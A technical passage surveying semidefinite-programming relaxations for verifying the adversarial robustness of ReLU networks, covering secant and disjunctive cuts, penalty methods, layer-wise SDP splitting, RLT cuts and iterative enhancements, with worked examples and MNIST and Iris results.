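The triangle relaxation did well only on the network trained for it. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons that can switch on or off within the box, since the triangle is exact for all the others. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons could switch in that network, compared with 75% in the one trained for the gradient bound. The semidefinite relaxation was less sensitive to training. Even on the network trained with the linear bound, it improved slightly on that bound. It took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the triangle relaxation.

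The comparison was somewhat unfair to the triangle on the deepest network, where both relaxations used intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic. The triangle depends heavily on these bounds because they fix the ends of every chord. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues gave both relaxations much better bounds, computed by solving a linear program for each neuron. They tested 200 MNIST images on a small fully connected network and allowed changes to each image of total length up to 1, so the inputs formed a ball. The triangle relaxation certified 9% of the images and the semidefinite relaxation certified 53%. The attack showed that no method could certify more than 54%.

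The gap had almost disappeared. However, the semidefinite relaxation does best when the inputs form a ball, as they did here, and Chiu and colleagues had trained the network so that its outputs change slowly with the input. The semidefinite relaxation took about 18 minutes per image, while the triangle relaxation took 75 seconds. The semidefinite relaxation was too slow to run on the eight larger networks in the same study.

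## Adding non-convex cuts to restore the missing inequality

The standard SDP relaxation is loose because it keeps M − wwᵀ ⪰ 0 and drops wwᵀ − M ⪰ 0. The most direct remedy is to restore the second inequality, and Ma and Sojoudi (2020) propose a way to do this in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*. Restoring it completely would close the whole gap. Cuts that follow from constraints already in the relaxation cannot close the gap, and Ma and Sojoudi prove that one popular cut is redundant because it is of this kind.

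A convex solver cannot handle the missing inequality directly, so the method approximates it with straight lines and derives linear cuts from them. Each cut holds for every actual run of the network, so the bound is valid at every stage, and a verifier can stop as soon as the bound falls below zero. The cuts depend on the current relaxed solution, so the verifier adds them only where that solution violates the rank-one condition.

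### One direction at a time

The missing inequality requires φᵀ(M − wwᵀ)φ ≤ 0 for every vector φ. Let t = φᵀw and T = φᵀMφ, which stands for t². For a single φ, the inequality is then T ≤ t². If we think of P as describing a random vector, T − t² is the variance of t, so the inequality requires that t not vary. In the vector picture, it requires the combination of vectors with weights φ to lie along e.

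Like X ≤ x², this condition is not convex, so Ma and Sojoudi call each of these inequalities a non-convex cut. Imposing them for the vectors of one basis is enough, because M − wwᵀ is positive semidefinite and so must be zero if φᵀ(M − wwᵀ)φ is zero for every φ in the basis.

The best directions to start with are those in which the current solution breaks the inequality most, and these are the eigenvectors of M − wwᵀ with large positive eigenvalues. (Ma and Sojoudi print the matrix with its sign reversed, but that version has no positive eigenvalues.) In the running example, the relaxed solution has x = 0.5, z = 1.25, X = 4 and Y = Z = 2.5, so M − wwᵀ has rows

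(3.75, 1.875), (1.875, 0.9375).

Both rows are multiples of (2, 1), the only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue. In this direction, t = 2x + z = 2.25, so t² is about 5.1, while T = 4X + 4Y + Z = 28.5.

### Penalising the violation

One could instead leave the constraints unchanged and subtract the violation from the objective. The violation summed over perpendicular unit vectors is the trace gap. Ma and Sojoudi object that the penalised maximum might fall below the true worst margin, which would make it useless as a bound. That cannot happen if the solver finds the actual maximum, because a true run of the network has a trace gap of zero and therefore no penalty.

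The solver may not find the global maximum. Subtracting T − t² adds the convex term t² to the objective we are maximising, which can create several local maxima. In the running example, the true maximum of z − 0.5x is 1.5, at x = 3. If we subtract the trace gap, the run at x = −1 becomes a local maximum with a value of 0.5. A solver that stopped there would report a bound one unit too low. If the margin were z − 0.5x − 1, it would report the network as safe even though the worst margin is 0.5.

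Luo, Bai and Peng (2019), in *Enhancing Semidefinite Relaxation for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming via Penalty Methods*, designed a penalty for problems with a linear objective. They show that it can give tighter bounds than the standard relaxation, and they solve the penalised problem with iterative and bisection procedures. As Ma and Sojoudi describe it, with the signs corrected, the penalty is the square root of cᵀ(M − wwᵀ)c, where c contains the margin's coefficients, so it equals the standard deviation of the margin.

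In the running example, this penalty closes the gap. The relaxed solution scores 0.875, but its margin has a standard deviation of about 0.48, so its penalised score is 0.39. The penalised maximum is 0.75, the same as the true maximum.

The penalty fails in the two-neuron example, where the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2 and the relaxation gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. At the relaxed solution, z⃗₁ and z⃗₂ lean away from e by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum lies along e, the margin has no variance, and the penalty leaves the bound unchanged. Ma and Sojoudi explain the general weakness: the penalty acts only in the direction c, and the relaxed solution may already satisfy the missing inequality there while violating it in other directions.

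### Secants

Saxena, Bonami and Lee (2008), in *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs*, developed another approach for general quadratic problems, and Ma and Sojoudi adapted it to neural networks. If t lies between l and u, the parabola t² lies on or below the chord that joins its values at l and u. This gives the secant cut

T ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

The relaxation already contains cuts of this form, because the box constraint X ≤ 2x + 3 is the secant cut for x itself. For other directions, l and u are not known in advance. Ma and Sojoudi find them by solving two auxiliary semidefinite programs, one that minimises φᵀw over the relaxation and one that maximises it.

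In the running example, 2x + z ranges from −2 to 9, so the secant cut is T ≤ 7t + 18. At t = 2.25, the cut allows T up to 33.75. The relaxed solution has T = 28.5, so the cut does not exclude it.

The interval is too wide. Saxena and colleagues note that the chord exceeds the parabola by up to (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval reduces the largest error by a factor of four. If we divide the range at its midpoint, 3.5, every true run satisfies at least one of

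- T ≤ 1.5t + 7, for t from −2 to 3.5, or
- T ≤ 12.5t − 31.5, for t from 3.5 to 9.

At t = 2.25, the first secant limits T to at most about 10.4, and the second would require T to be negative. The relaxed solution satisfies neither.

Saxena and colleagues split the range at the current solution's value of t, where both secants touch the parabola and the violation is largest. Ma and Sojoudi space the dividing points evenly, which they prove minimises the total area between the parabola and the secants. Even spacing does not take the current solution into account, but this matters less when there are many points.

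### One cut for all the pieces

A convex solver cannot use a condition of the form "one of these inequalities holds". The verifier can instead solve the relaxation separately on each piece and take the largest result, as in branch and bound, but the number of cases multiplies with each new direction. Two directions with 21 pieces each produce 441 cases. A disjunctive cut avoids this growth because it is a single linear inequality that holds on every piece. The verifier can add cuts from different directions to the original relaxation without splitting it into cases.

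A disjunctive cut may be unable to remove the relaxed solution even when every piece excludes it. Any linear inequality that holds on both pieces also holds for the average of a point from each. In the symmetric example from the previous section, where x ranges from −1 to 1, the midpoint solution has x = 0, z = 0.5, X = 1 and Y = Z = 0.5. This solution violates the missing inequality in the direction (2, 1), and if we split the range of 2x + z at its current value, neither piece contains it. But no valid linear cut can remove it, because it is the average of two true runs.

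The running example has such a cut, and the easiest way to find it is to split on x at 1. On the lower piece, from −1 to 1, the secant cut for x is X ≤ 1. This limits z to at most (x + 1)/2, so the objective z − 0.75x is at most 0.5 − 0.25x, which peaks at 0.75 when x = −1. On the upper piece, from 1 to 3, the secant cut is X ≤ 4x − 3, so the objective is at most −0.25x + 0.5√(4x − 3). This bound increases with x across the piece and reaches 0.75 at x = 3.

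The inequality z − 0.75x ≤ 0.75 therefore holds on both pieces. It removes the relaxed solution, whose value is 0.875, and closes the gap. Splitting 2x + z at 3.5 gives the same bound on each piece and the same cut. This cut is also the chord of the triangle relaxation, so a verifier could have added it without splitting. In other directions and in deeper networks, however, there is no ready-made formula for the cuts.

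### The cut-generating program

In general, a linear program searches for the cut. Let χ be the list of all entries of w and M, and let χ* be their values at the current solution. Write the linear constraints of the relaxation as Aχ ≤ b, and the secant cut for piece q as D_qχ ≤ d_q. The cut takes the form αᵀχ ≤ β, and the program chooses α and β to make the violation as large as possible:

- maximise αᵀχ* − β
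- subject to α = Aᵀμ_q + D_qᵀν_q for every piece q,
- β ≥ bᵀμ_q + d_qᵀν_q for every piece q,
- μ_q ≥ 0 and ν_q ≥ 0,
- and a condition that fixes the overall scale of the multipliers.

The multipliers μ_q and ν_q prove that the cut is valid on piece q, because multiplying the constraints by these non-negative numbers and adding them up gives αᵀχ on the left side and at most β on the right. Each piece has its own multipliers, but they must all prove the same inequality. The scale condition is needed because doubling α and β would otherwise double the violation without changing the cut. If the optimum is positive, the solution gives a cut that removes χ*.

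Saxena and colleagues use the equation for α, while Ma and Sojoudi print an inequality in its place. The inequality is safe only if no entry of χ can be negative, which holds for ReLU activations but not necessarily for inputs.

In 2008, Saxena and colleagues also measured how much this step contributes. They recorded how much of the gap between a linear relaxation and the true optimum each method closed on 129 optimisation problems with up to 50 variables, with a limit of one hour each. None of the problems involved neural networks.

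| Method | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Convex cuts that approximate the semidefinite condition | 24.8% |
| The same, with one secant cut per direction | 44.4% |
| The same, with disjunctive cuts in place of secants | 76.5% |
| The same, with further directions chosen for narrow ranges | 80.9% |

Disjunctive cuts closed far more of the gap than single secants, even though each came from a split into only two pieces. The last row uses combinations of eigenvectors chosen to make the range along each direction as narrow as possible, since a narrow range reduces the secant error. Ma and Sojoudi use only the plain eigenvectors.

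### What the program loses without the semidefinite condition

Ma and Sojoudi state that the linear system in this program represents the whole relaxation, because every constraint becomes linear after lifting. But P ⪰ 0 is an exception, since it is equivalent to infinitely many linear inequalities (aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a), which no finite linear system reproduces exactly.

In the running example, the cut depends on this condition. On the lower piece, the proof uses the lifted square of 1 + x − 2z, which equals 1 + 2x + X − 4z because Z = Y. This square is nonnegative if P ⪰ 0, and combining that with X ≤ 1 gives z ≤ (x + 1)/2. On the upper piece, the proof uses the lifted square of 3 + x − 2z in the same way.

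Without these inequalities, nothing in the linear system limits z from above, and no cut exists. Consider the two points

- x = −1, z = 0.2, X = 1, Y = Z = 2.5, and
- x = 3, z = 3, X = 9, Y = Z = 2.5.

Each point satisfies all the linear constraints and the secant cut for its piece. But their weighted average, with 5/8 on the first point and 3/8 on the second, is exactly the relaxed solution, so any linear inequality that holds at both points also holds there. Dividing the range of x more finely does not help, because the points are at the two ends, where the secants are already exact.

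Saxena and colleagues handled this with an outer approximation, a finite set of linear inequalities that includes some of those implied by the semidefinite condition. When they removed the convex cuts that represent this condition, the average share of the gap closed by their basic disjunctive method fell from 76.5% to 41.5%. The drop shows how much the condition matters, but it does not isolate the condition's effect on cut generation, because removing those cuts also weakened the relaxation itself.

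Lodi, Tanneau and Vielma (2019), in *Disjunctive cuts in Mixed-Integer Conic Optimization*, point out that an outer approximation built only around the current solution may fail to produce a violated cut even when one exists. Other researchers have solved an auxiliary non-linear problem to decide where to build the approximation, or refined it repeatedly until a cut appears. Lodi and colleagues instead replace the linear program with a conic one. For a semidefinite constraint, the multiplier is then a positive semidefinite matrix, so the search covers all the inequalities aᵀPa ≥ 0 at once. They also show that only some choices of scale condition guarantee that the conic program has a solution.

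Ma and Sojoudi claim that if their linear program finds no violation, no cut exists for the chosen pieces. That is true only relative to the linear constraints they include in the program. Their cuts improved the bounds in their experiment, so either those constraints were sometimes enough or their code used inequalities that the paper does not list.

### The full algorithm

For each wrong class, the method of Ma and Sojoudi works as follows.

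1. Solve the standard SDP relaxation to obtain w* and M*.
2. Find the eigenvectors φ of M* − w*w*ᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold γ.
3. For each φ, solve two semidefinite programs to find the smallest and largest possible values of φᵀw.
4. Divide this range evenly with Q points, and write down the secant cut for each of the Q + 1 pieces.
5. Solve the cut-generating program, and keep the cut if it removes the current solution.
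6. Solve the relaxation again with all the cuts found so far, and return to step 2.

The printed algorithm repeats this a fixed number of times. Step 3 uses the original relaxation without the accumulated cuts, so the ranges are wider than necessary. Saxena and colleagues compute the ranges with linear programs instead of semidefinite ones. Interval arithmetic would take even less computation, but wider ranges give weaker secants.

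### How far the guarantee reaches

Ma and Sojoudi prove that each round's bound is at least the true worst margin, because the cuts are valid, and at most the previous bound, because the cuts accumulate. Their theorem also gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that a new cut strictly lowers the bound.

The first condition is that the margin's coefficients, padded with zeros, form a vector that P maps to zero. They expect this to be common in deep networks because P is large. But multiplying the first row of P by this vector gives the relaxed margin, so the condition as printed can hold only when the current bound is zero. The second condition is that the number of dividing points goes to infinity. In practice, then, the theorem guarantees only that the bound will not get worse.

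Ma and Sojoudi also claim that the method becomes exact with infinitely many dividing points and infinitely many rounds, if the eigenvalue threshold is zero. Their argument relies on a corollary that, with enough dividing points, every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has a cut. The symmetric example contradicts this, because no valid cut can remove its midpoint solution, which has a positive eigenvalue. This is harmless in that case, since the gap is already zero. More generally, the proof does not rule out that the bounds fall at every step but converge to a limit above the true value.

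The theory behind the method is firmer in the original setting. Saxena and colleagues prove that the gap can be closed in n steps, one for each of n perpendicular directions, where n is the length of w. The first step imposes T ≤ t² exactly in the first direction and takes the convex hull of the result, meaning the smallest convex set that contains it. Each later step does the same with the next direction, starting from the previous hull. The gap is then zero because the final set is the convex hull of the true solutions.

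Each step is difficult because it requires optimising over a set with one exact non-convex condition, which Saxena and colleagues suspect is itself NP-hard. Exact verification is NP-hard, so the scheme cannot avoid heavy computation, which it needs here to compute the convex hulls.

For a neural network, we need to impose the condition only on the input coordinates. If every input vector lies along e, so do the weighted sums in the first layer. The spherical caps then shrink to single points, and the same argument applies to every later layer. In the two-neuron example, imposing the condition exactly for x₂ alone reduces the bound from 2.41 to about 2.10. Imposing it for x₁ as well gives the true maximum of 2.

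This favours splitting on inputs when there are few of them. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, by the same group, does this by partitioning the input set and solving a relaxation on each part. The eigenvectors used for disjunctive cuts generally mix inputs with activations from every layer. They correspond to the current solution's largest errors, but a network with four inputs and hundreds of neurons may produce far more than four such eigenvectors.

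### The Iris experiment

Ma and Sojoudi tested the algorithm on classifiers for the Iris data set, which contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks had 5, 10 or 15 hidden layers and 99% accuracy on test data. Each input could change by up to 0.15 for the networks with 5 and 10 layers and by up to 0.075 for those with 15. The algorithm ran for at most ten rounds. Each cell in the table below gives the share of inputs certified, followed by the average trace gap.

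| Iris, 2020 | Standard SDP relaxation | Penalty of Luo and colleagues | Algorithm of Ma and Sojoudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, Q = 20 | 100%, 0.0000005 | 100%, 0.48 | 100%, 0.0000005 |
| 10 layers, Q = 5 | 0%, 31.2 | 0%, 20.4 | 80%, 27.1 |
| 15 layers, Q = 5 | 0%, 491.7 | 0%, 228.7 | 60%, 61.1 |
| 15 layers, Q = 20 | 0%, 513.7 | 0%, 198.8 | 100%, 70.1 |

For the deeper networks, the standard relaxation and the penalty certified none of the inputs, while the cuts certified most or all of them. This is the best evidence for the method, and it required only 5 or 20 dividing points rather than the infinite number in the theorems.

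The algorithm could certify inputs without making the relaxation exact. With 15 layers and 20 dividing points, it certified every input even though the average trace gap was still about 70, so the matrices were far from rank one. The bounds were below zero, which is enough for a proof. A smaller trace gap also did not always mean a better bound. At 10 layers, the penalty reduced the trace gap more than the cuts did but certified no inputs. The trace gap measures total variance, and much of that variance may not affect the margin.

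Each percentage is probably based on only five flowers, since all the percentages are multiples of 20 and the accompanying plots show five inputs per network. Ma and Sojoudi attribute the improvement from 60% to 100% at 15 layers to the larger number of dividing points. But the standard relaxation, which has no dividing points, also gives different trace gaps in those two rows, so the rows probably involve different networks or inputs. That difference may explain part of the improvement.

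Ma and Sojoudi also give no exact worst margins for comparison, so the size of the remaining relaxation gap is unknown. Exact methods are well suited to networks with four inputs, and Tjeng and colleagues had used mixed-integer programming on a much larger image classifier three years earlier. Ma and Sojoudi do not compare their algorithm with mixed-integer programming or branch and bound.

Some of the standard relaxation's failures on Iris may be numerical, caused by the loss of interior points that Ueda and colleagues describe, but the large trace gaps suggest that the relaxation was also loose. *(DNN)²* (2026) uses a tighter cone instead of secants and reports bounds that are closer to exact, matching the mixed-integer optimum in 95% of instances.

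### Running time and size

With 10 hidden layers, each of five inputs took between 143 and 166 seconds. The cut-generating program took 85 to 100 of those seconds, or about 60%. Ma and Sojoudi argue that this program should scale well, because linear programs are easier than semidefinite ones and most of the constraints involve few variables. The secant cuts are an exception, since an eigenvector usually has non-zero weights on most neurons and each secant therefore involves nearly every entry of M.

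For a network with 1,000 neurons, ignoring the inputs, w has 1,000 entries and M has 500,500 distinct ones, so each cut has 501,500 coefficients. The standard relaxation has about four linear constraints per neuron, so each piece needs about 4,000 multipliers. With 20 dividing points there are 21 pieces, which add about 84,000 variables. The program for a single direction therefore has about 586,000 variables. It also has about 10.5 million equations, because every coefficient of the cut must match on all 21 pieces.

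This count leaves out the semidefinite condition. Lodi and colleagues' conic version would add a positive semidefinite matrix with 1,001 rows for each piece, which comes to about 10.5 million more unknowns in total.

The number of semidefinite programs depends on how many eigenvalues exceed the threshold. If ten exceed it in every round, the verifier solves 20 programs per round to find the ranges and one to update the solution. Ten rounds plus the initial relaxation require 211 programs for each wrong class, or 1,899 for a classifier with ten classes. If all 1,000 eigenvalues exceeded the threshold in every round, the total would be 180,099.

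The standard relaxation needs only nine. In 2018 it took about 25 minutes per image on networks with 500 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, for which P is slightly larger than in this example. At that speed, even the smaller total would take more than three days per image, not counting the time to generate cuts.

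## Adding linear cuts and solving a sequence of convex problems

The secant method of Ma and Sojoudi has to search for each cut and then solve a full-size semidefinite program again. Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London avoided both steps by using linear cuts with a known formula and splitting the matrix into smaller ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) combines the semidefinite relaxation with the triangle relaxation. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) adds constraints formed from products of bounds. *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) adds a non-linear constraint and reaches the optimum of the resulting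 problem by solving a sequence of convex problems.

Their main argument for these methods is cost, and in 2022 Lan and colleagues judged that the secant method was unlikely to scale.

### One matrix for each pair of layers

In a feed-forward network, each layer depends only on the layer before it. The standard relaxation therefore has no linear constraint on, for example, the product of an input and a neuron in the second hidden layer. Batten and colleagues omit these products by replacing P with a chain of smaller matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. The matrix for layers xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ represents the pairwise products of the entries of (1, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁). Each small matrix must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must agree on the entries for the layer they share.

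The small matrices give the same bound as the single large matrix. Any feasible P yields feasible small matrices, because every block on the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix is positive semidefinite. Conversely, we can combine feasible small matrices into a feasible P by finding values for the missing products. Suppose the first matrix describes a Gaussian random vector (x₀, x₁) and the second describes (x₁, x₂), with the same means and average products for x₁. We can draw x₁ first, then draw x₀ and x₂ independently, each from its distribution given x₁. The combined vector reproduces both matrices, and its average products fill in the missing entries. Batten and colleagues rely on a general theorem of this kind for chordal graphs, in which every loop of four or more points has an edge joining two points that aren't neighbors on the loop. A chain of layers is chordal because it has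 no loops.

For a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 1,585 rows. Splitting it gives one matrix with 885 rows and seven with 201 each, but the agreement conditions add 5,150 equations for each shared layer, or 36,050 in total. Lan and colleagues give the time for one step of an interior-point solver as O(n³m + n²m² + m³), where n is the size of the largest matrix and m is the number of equations. Splitting reduces n but increases m, so Batten and colleagues used an existing routine that balances the two.

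A faster version, FastSDP, requires neighbouring matrices to agree only on the activations and not on their products, so the squares can differ between matrices. In the redundant two-layer example, where y = max(z, 0) and z lies between 0 and 3, the standard relaxation allows y to be about 1.42 when z = 1.25 and Z = 2.5. If Z can differ in the second matrix, it can rise to 3.75 there, which allows y to reach 1.59. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, FastSDP took 31 seconds per image instead of 545 but certified only 24% of images instead of 75%. The triangle relaxation alone certified 21%.

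Splitting the matrix also limits which cuts a verifier can add. The secant cuts from eigenvectors generally involve products of neurons in distant layers, which the small matrices do not contain. The cuts below involve only neighbouring layers, so the verifier can still add them.

### The triangle as a cut

The chord forming the triangle's upper side is linear in the first-row entries of P, so the semidefinite program can include it directly.

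In the running example, the cut is z ≤ 0.75(x + 1). It excludes the relaxed solution, x = 0.5 and z = 1.25, because it limits z to 1.125 when x = 0.5. The cut also closes the gap, since the triangle relaxation alone gives the true maximum of 0.75.

The cut also helps with stable neurons, for which the semidefinite constraints alone are not exact. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum s lies between −4 and 0, those constraints allow an output z of 0.5 at s = −1, although the neuron never switches on. The cut becomes z ≤ 0 if the neuron is always off and z ≤ s if it is always on. Once the cut has fixed an output at zero, the verifier can delete that neuron's row and column from the matrix. In the redundant two-layer example, the cut forces y = z and removes the extra looseness from the second layer.

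Batten and colleagues prove that the combined relaxation, which they call LayerSDP, is at least as tight as both the triangle relaxation and the standard SDP relaxation. They also show that the standard relaxation can be weak outside artificial examples. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the standard relaxation certified fewer images than the triangle at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

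*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) points out that the cut can exclude matrices whose components all obey the ReLU. Suppose x takes the values 2.44 and −1.44 with equal probability, and z = max(x, 0). Then x averages 0.5, x² averages 4, and z averages about 1.22. The standard constraints allow these averages, but the cut excludes them. This is possible because −1.44 lies outside the interval from −1 to 3, and the chord is valid only for averages of values inside that interval.

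The cut doesn't help with the two-neuron example, where z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). At the relaxed solution, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and both activations are about 1.21, which is below the chords' upper limit of 1.5. The bound on z₁ + z₂ therefore stays at 2.41, compared with a true maximum of 2.

### Multiplying bounds

Lan and colleagues used the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) to look for further linear cuts. If two quantities are non-negative on every run, so is their product. Expanding this product gives a quadratic inequality, and replacing each product of variables with its entry in P makes it linear.

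Most of their cuts pair an activation z with one of its incoming values x. Let l and u denote the lower and upper bounds of each. The cuts come from

- (z − l_z)(x − l_x) ≥ 0,
- (z − l_z)(u_x − x) ≥ 0, and
- (u_z − z)(x − l_x) ≥ 0.

Multiplying the two remaining factors gives another valid inequality, (u_z − z)(u_x − x) ≥ 0, which Lan and colleagues do not include.

A neuron with two inputs illustrates the effect of these cuts. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, let z = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), and maximise z − x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1, z never exceeds x₂, so the true maximum is 0. The triangle relaxation gives 0.5. The standard SDP relaxation gives (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.21, and adding the triangle cut does not change this bound.

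At the relaxed solution, z is about 0.35 but P[x₁z] is about 0.43, which is impossible in a real run because x₁ is at most 1. Expanding z(1 − x₁) ≥ 0 gives the cut P[x₁z] ≤ z, which excludes this solution. The ReLU equation is Z = P[x₁z] + P[x₂z] − z, so the cut implies Z ≤ P[x₂z]. By the same argument as for a single neuron with input x₂, z is then at most (x₂ + √x₂)/2. The objective is therefore at most (√x₂ − x₂)/2, which peaks at 0.125 when x₂ = 0.25. The cut has reduced the gap from 0.21 to 0.125.

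This example contradicts Ma and Sojoudi's claim that RLT cuts add computing time but cannot reduce the gap. Their proof covers only the inequality s(s − z) ≥ 0, which does follow from the standard relaxation. Both factors in that inequality belong to the same neuron, and the proof does not cover products of a neuron with one of its inputs.

### Products within a layer

Lan and colleagues also multiply quantities from the same layer. For two neurons j and k, they use zⱼ(u_k − z_k) ≥ 0, and they multiply zⱼ by the distance between z_k and its chord. For the input layer they use xⱼ(u_k − x_k) ≥ 0, which requires non-negative inputs. An attacker may push a black pixel below zero unless the verifier restricts the box to valid images. The experiments use only the cuts between layers, so they avoid this problem.

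Lan and colleagues discard one product that would have been useful. Since z ≥ s for every neuron, (zⱼ − sⱼ)(z_k − s_k) ≥ 0 holds on every run. They dismiss this cut as weaker than the semidefinite condition, but that is true only when j = k, because a positive semidefinite matrix has a non-negative diagonal but can have negative off-diagonal entries.

In the two-neuron example, the relaxed solution satisfies all the cuts that Lan and colleagues keep between a neuron and an input or between the two neurons. But it violates the discarded cut (z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂) ≥ 0, since the product is about −0.21. Up to rotation of its vectors, this is the only solution that reaches 2.41, so adding the discarded cut would lower the bound. It would not close the gap, because a relaxed solution with a value of 2.25 satisfies it. Requiring all such products to be non-negative leads to the tighter cone in the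 next section.

Azuma and colleagues discuss another cut for pairs of neurons, (zⱼ − z_k)(zⱼ − z_k − sⱼ + s_k) ≤ 0. With the ReLU equations, it simplifies to zⱼ(z_k − s_k) + z_k(zⱼ − sⱼ) ≥ 0, where both products are non-negative on every run of the network. The relaxed solution of the two-neuron example also satisfies this cut. The tightness results of Azuma and colleagues do not depend on the cut.

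### Adding the cuts in batches

The number of products grows quickly with layer width. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 100 neurons produce 30,000 cuts between the layers and 19,800 within the second layer. For 784 inputs and a first hidden layer of 100 neurons, the total is 868,872, mostly from pairs of pixels. The standard relaxation has only about four linear constraints per neuron.

Lan and colleagues therefore use only the cuts between layers and add them in batches. For each neuron, they sort the incoming weights by absolute value. In the first round, they add the cuts for the 10% of incoming values with the largest weights and solve the relaxation. If the result is inconclusive, they raise the share to 20% and solve again. Each round keeps all the earlier cuts, so the bound cannot get worse. The verifier can stop as soon as it has a proof.

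The order is based on the idea that products with heavily weighted inputs restrict the activation most. For the neuron max(0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, 0), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the cuts for x₂ alone give almost the same feasible region as the full set. This order requires no search, but it does not use the current relaxed solution, so a batch may contain many cuts that the solution already satisfies. It also does not use the input ranges, and a large weight matters little if its input can hardly change.

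To choose the batch size, Lan and colleagues computed the possible outputs of random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 4 to 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons. They increased the share of cuts from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The first 20% gave most of the improvement, and later cuts increased the running time more. The cuts helped deeper networks more. The same pattern appeared when they varied the width of three-layer networks from 10 to 100 neurons.

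### A non-linear constraint

The 2023 method returns to the missing half of the rank-one condition. For each small matrix Pᵢ, with first column vᵢ, Lan and colleagues choose a vector φᵢ and require

φᵢᵀ(Pᵢ − vᵢvᵢᵀ)φᵢ = 0.

Lan and colleagues' constraint, like the cuts of Ma and Sojoudi, requires a combination of entries to have no variance. Ma and Sojoudi impose this condition in many directions, while Lan and colleagues impose it in only one direction per matrix, which they fix in advance.

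These directions come from the neurons that are always on. For such a neuron, z = s, so the sum of s − z over a layer's always-on neurons is zero on every run. For each matrix except the last, the combination is this sum plus a constant. The triangle cut already makes the average of the sum zero, and the new constraint also makes its variance zero. For the last matrix, the combination is the margin plus the sum for that layer.

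Only the last of these constraints is non-linear, although Lan and colleagues treat them all that way. In the other matrices, the combination has a known average δ, so zero variance means φᵢᵀPᵢφᵢ = δ². This equation is linear in Pᵢ, so a verifier could add it to the relaxation directly.

The last constraint is non-linear because the margin is unknown. If the last hidden layer has no always-on neurons, the constraint requires the margin to have zero variance. Luo, Bai and Peng penalise this variance. Lan and colleagues object that Luo, Bai and Peng's condition affects only the last matrix, and they add the constraints from always-on neurons to constrain the earlier layers too.

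### How the sequence works

Let t be the combination for the last matrix. It equals the margin on every run, and in the relaxation the two have the same average. The algorithm, converted to maximisation, works as follows.

1. Solve LayerSDP to obtain an upper bound U on the margin.
2. Keep the constraints of LayerSDP, require the average of t to be at most U, and minimise the average of (t − U)². Add the corresponding variances from the earlier matrices, multiplied by a large weight.
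3. Lower U by the square root of this minimum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the minimum is close to zero or the bound is low enough for a proof.

Each problem in the sequence is convex. If T is the entry that stands for t², the average of (t − U)² is T − 2Ut + U². Since U is a fixed number from the previous step, this expression is linear in the matrix. The variance, T − t², is not linear because t is unknown.

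The bound U remains valid at every step. Let m* be the maximum of the enhanced relaxation, which is LayerSDP with all the zero-variance constraints, and suppose that U is at least m*. The matrix that attains m* is a candidate in step 2. Its t has no variance, so its average of (t − U)² is (U − m*)², and the earlier variances are also zero. The minimum in step 2 is therefore at most (U − m*)², so subtracting its square root from U leaves a value of at least m*. Every true run satisfies the enhanced relaxation, so m* is at least the true worst margin.

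In their implementation, Lan and colleagues report the average of t from step 2 instead of the new U. Both are valid bounds, but the new U is never worse, because the minimum is at least the squared distance between U and the average of t. Subtracting the square root of the minimum from U therefore gives a value no greater than that average. Either bound needs an accurate solution, because an error of 10⁻⁸ in a minimum near zero can change its square root by 10⁻⁴.

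On the running example without the triangle cut, the method starts from U = 0.875. The first step lowers U to about 0.765, and the average of t is about 0.776. Both are below 0.8, so one step is enough to prove safety. A second step lowers U to about 0.752, close to the true maximum of 0.75.

By the convergence theorem, the bounds approach m*. U decreases but never drops below m*, so the steps must shrink towards zero. Once the minimum in step 2 is zero, t has no variance and equals U, so a solution of the enhanced relaxation attains U. Lan and colleagues observed convergence after finitely many steps in their experiments, but they leave open how many steps the method may need.

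This limit can be above the true worst margin. In the two-neuron example, neither neuron is always on, and z₁ + z₂ already has zero variance at the relaxed solution. The enhanced relaxation therefore has the same maximum as the standard one, 2.41, and the algorithm stops.

### Results from 2021 to 2023

All three papers used networks trained on MNIST and tested the first 100 images. The table below gives the share of images that each method certified. The results for the standard relaxation come from the 2023 paper. The 2022 method used up to 20% of the cuts between layers. The attack limit is the share of images on which an attack failed, so no method can certify a larger share.

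| Hidden layers, ε | Attack limit | Standard SDP relaxation | Batten and colleagues, 2021 | Lan and colleagues, 2022 | Lan and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 and 50 neurons, 0.1 | 94% | 82% | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| One of 500, gradient-trained, 0.1 | 84% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Five of 100, 0.026 | 91% | 52% | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| Eight of 100, 0.026 | 86% | 22% | 35% | 70% | 47% |
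| Five of 200, 0.015 | 96% | 76% | 92% | not tested | 94% |
| Eight of 200, 0.015 | 91% | not tested | 42% | not tested | not tested |

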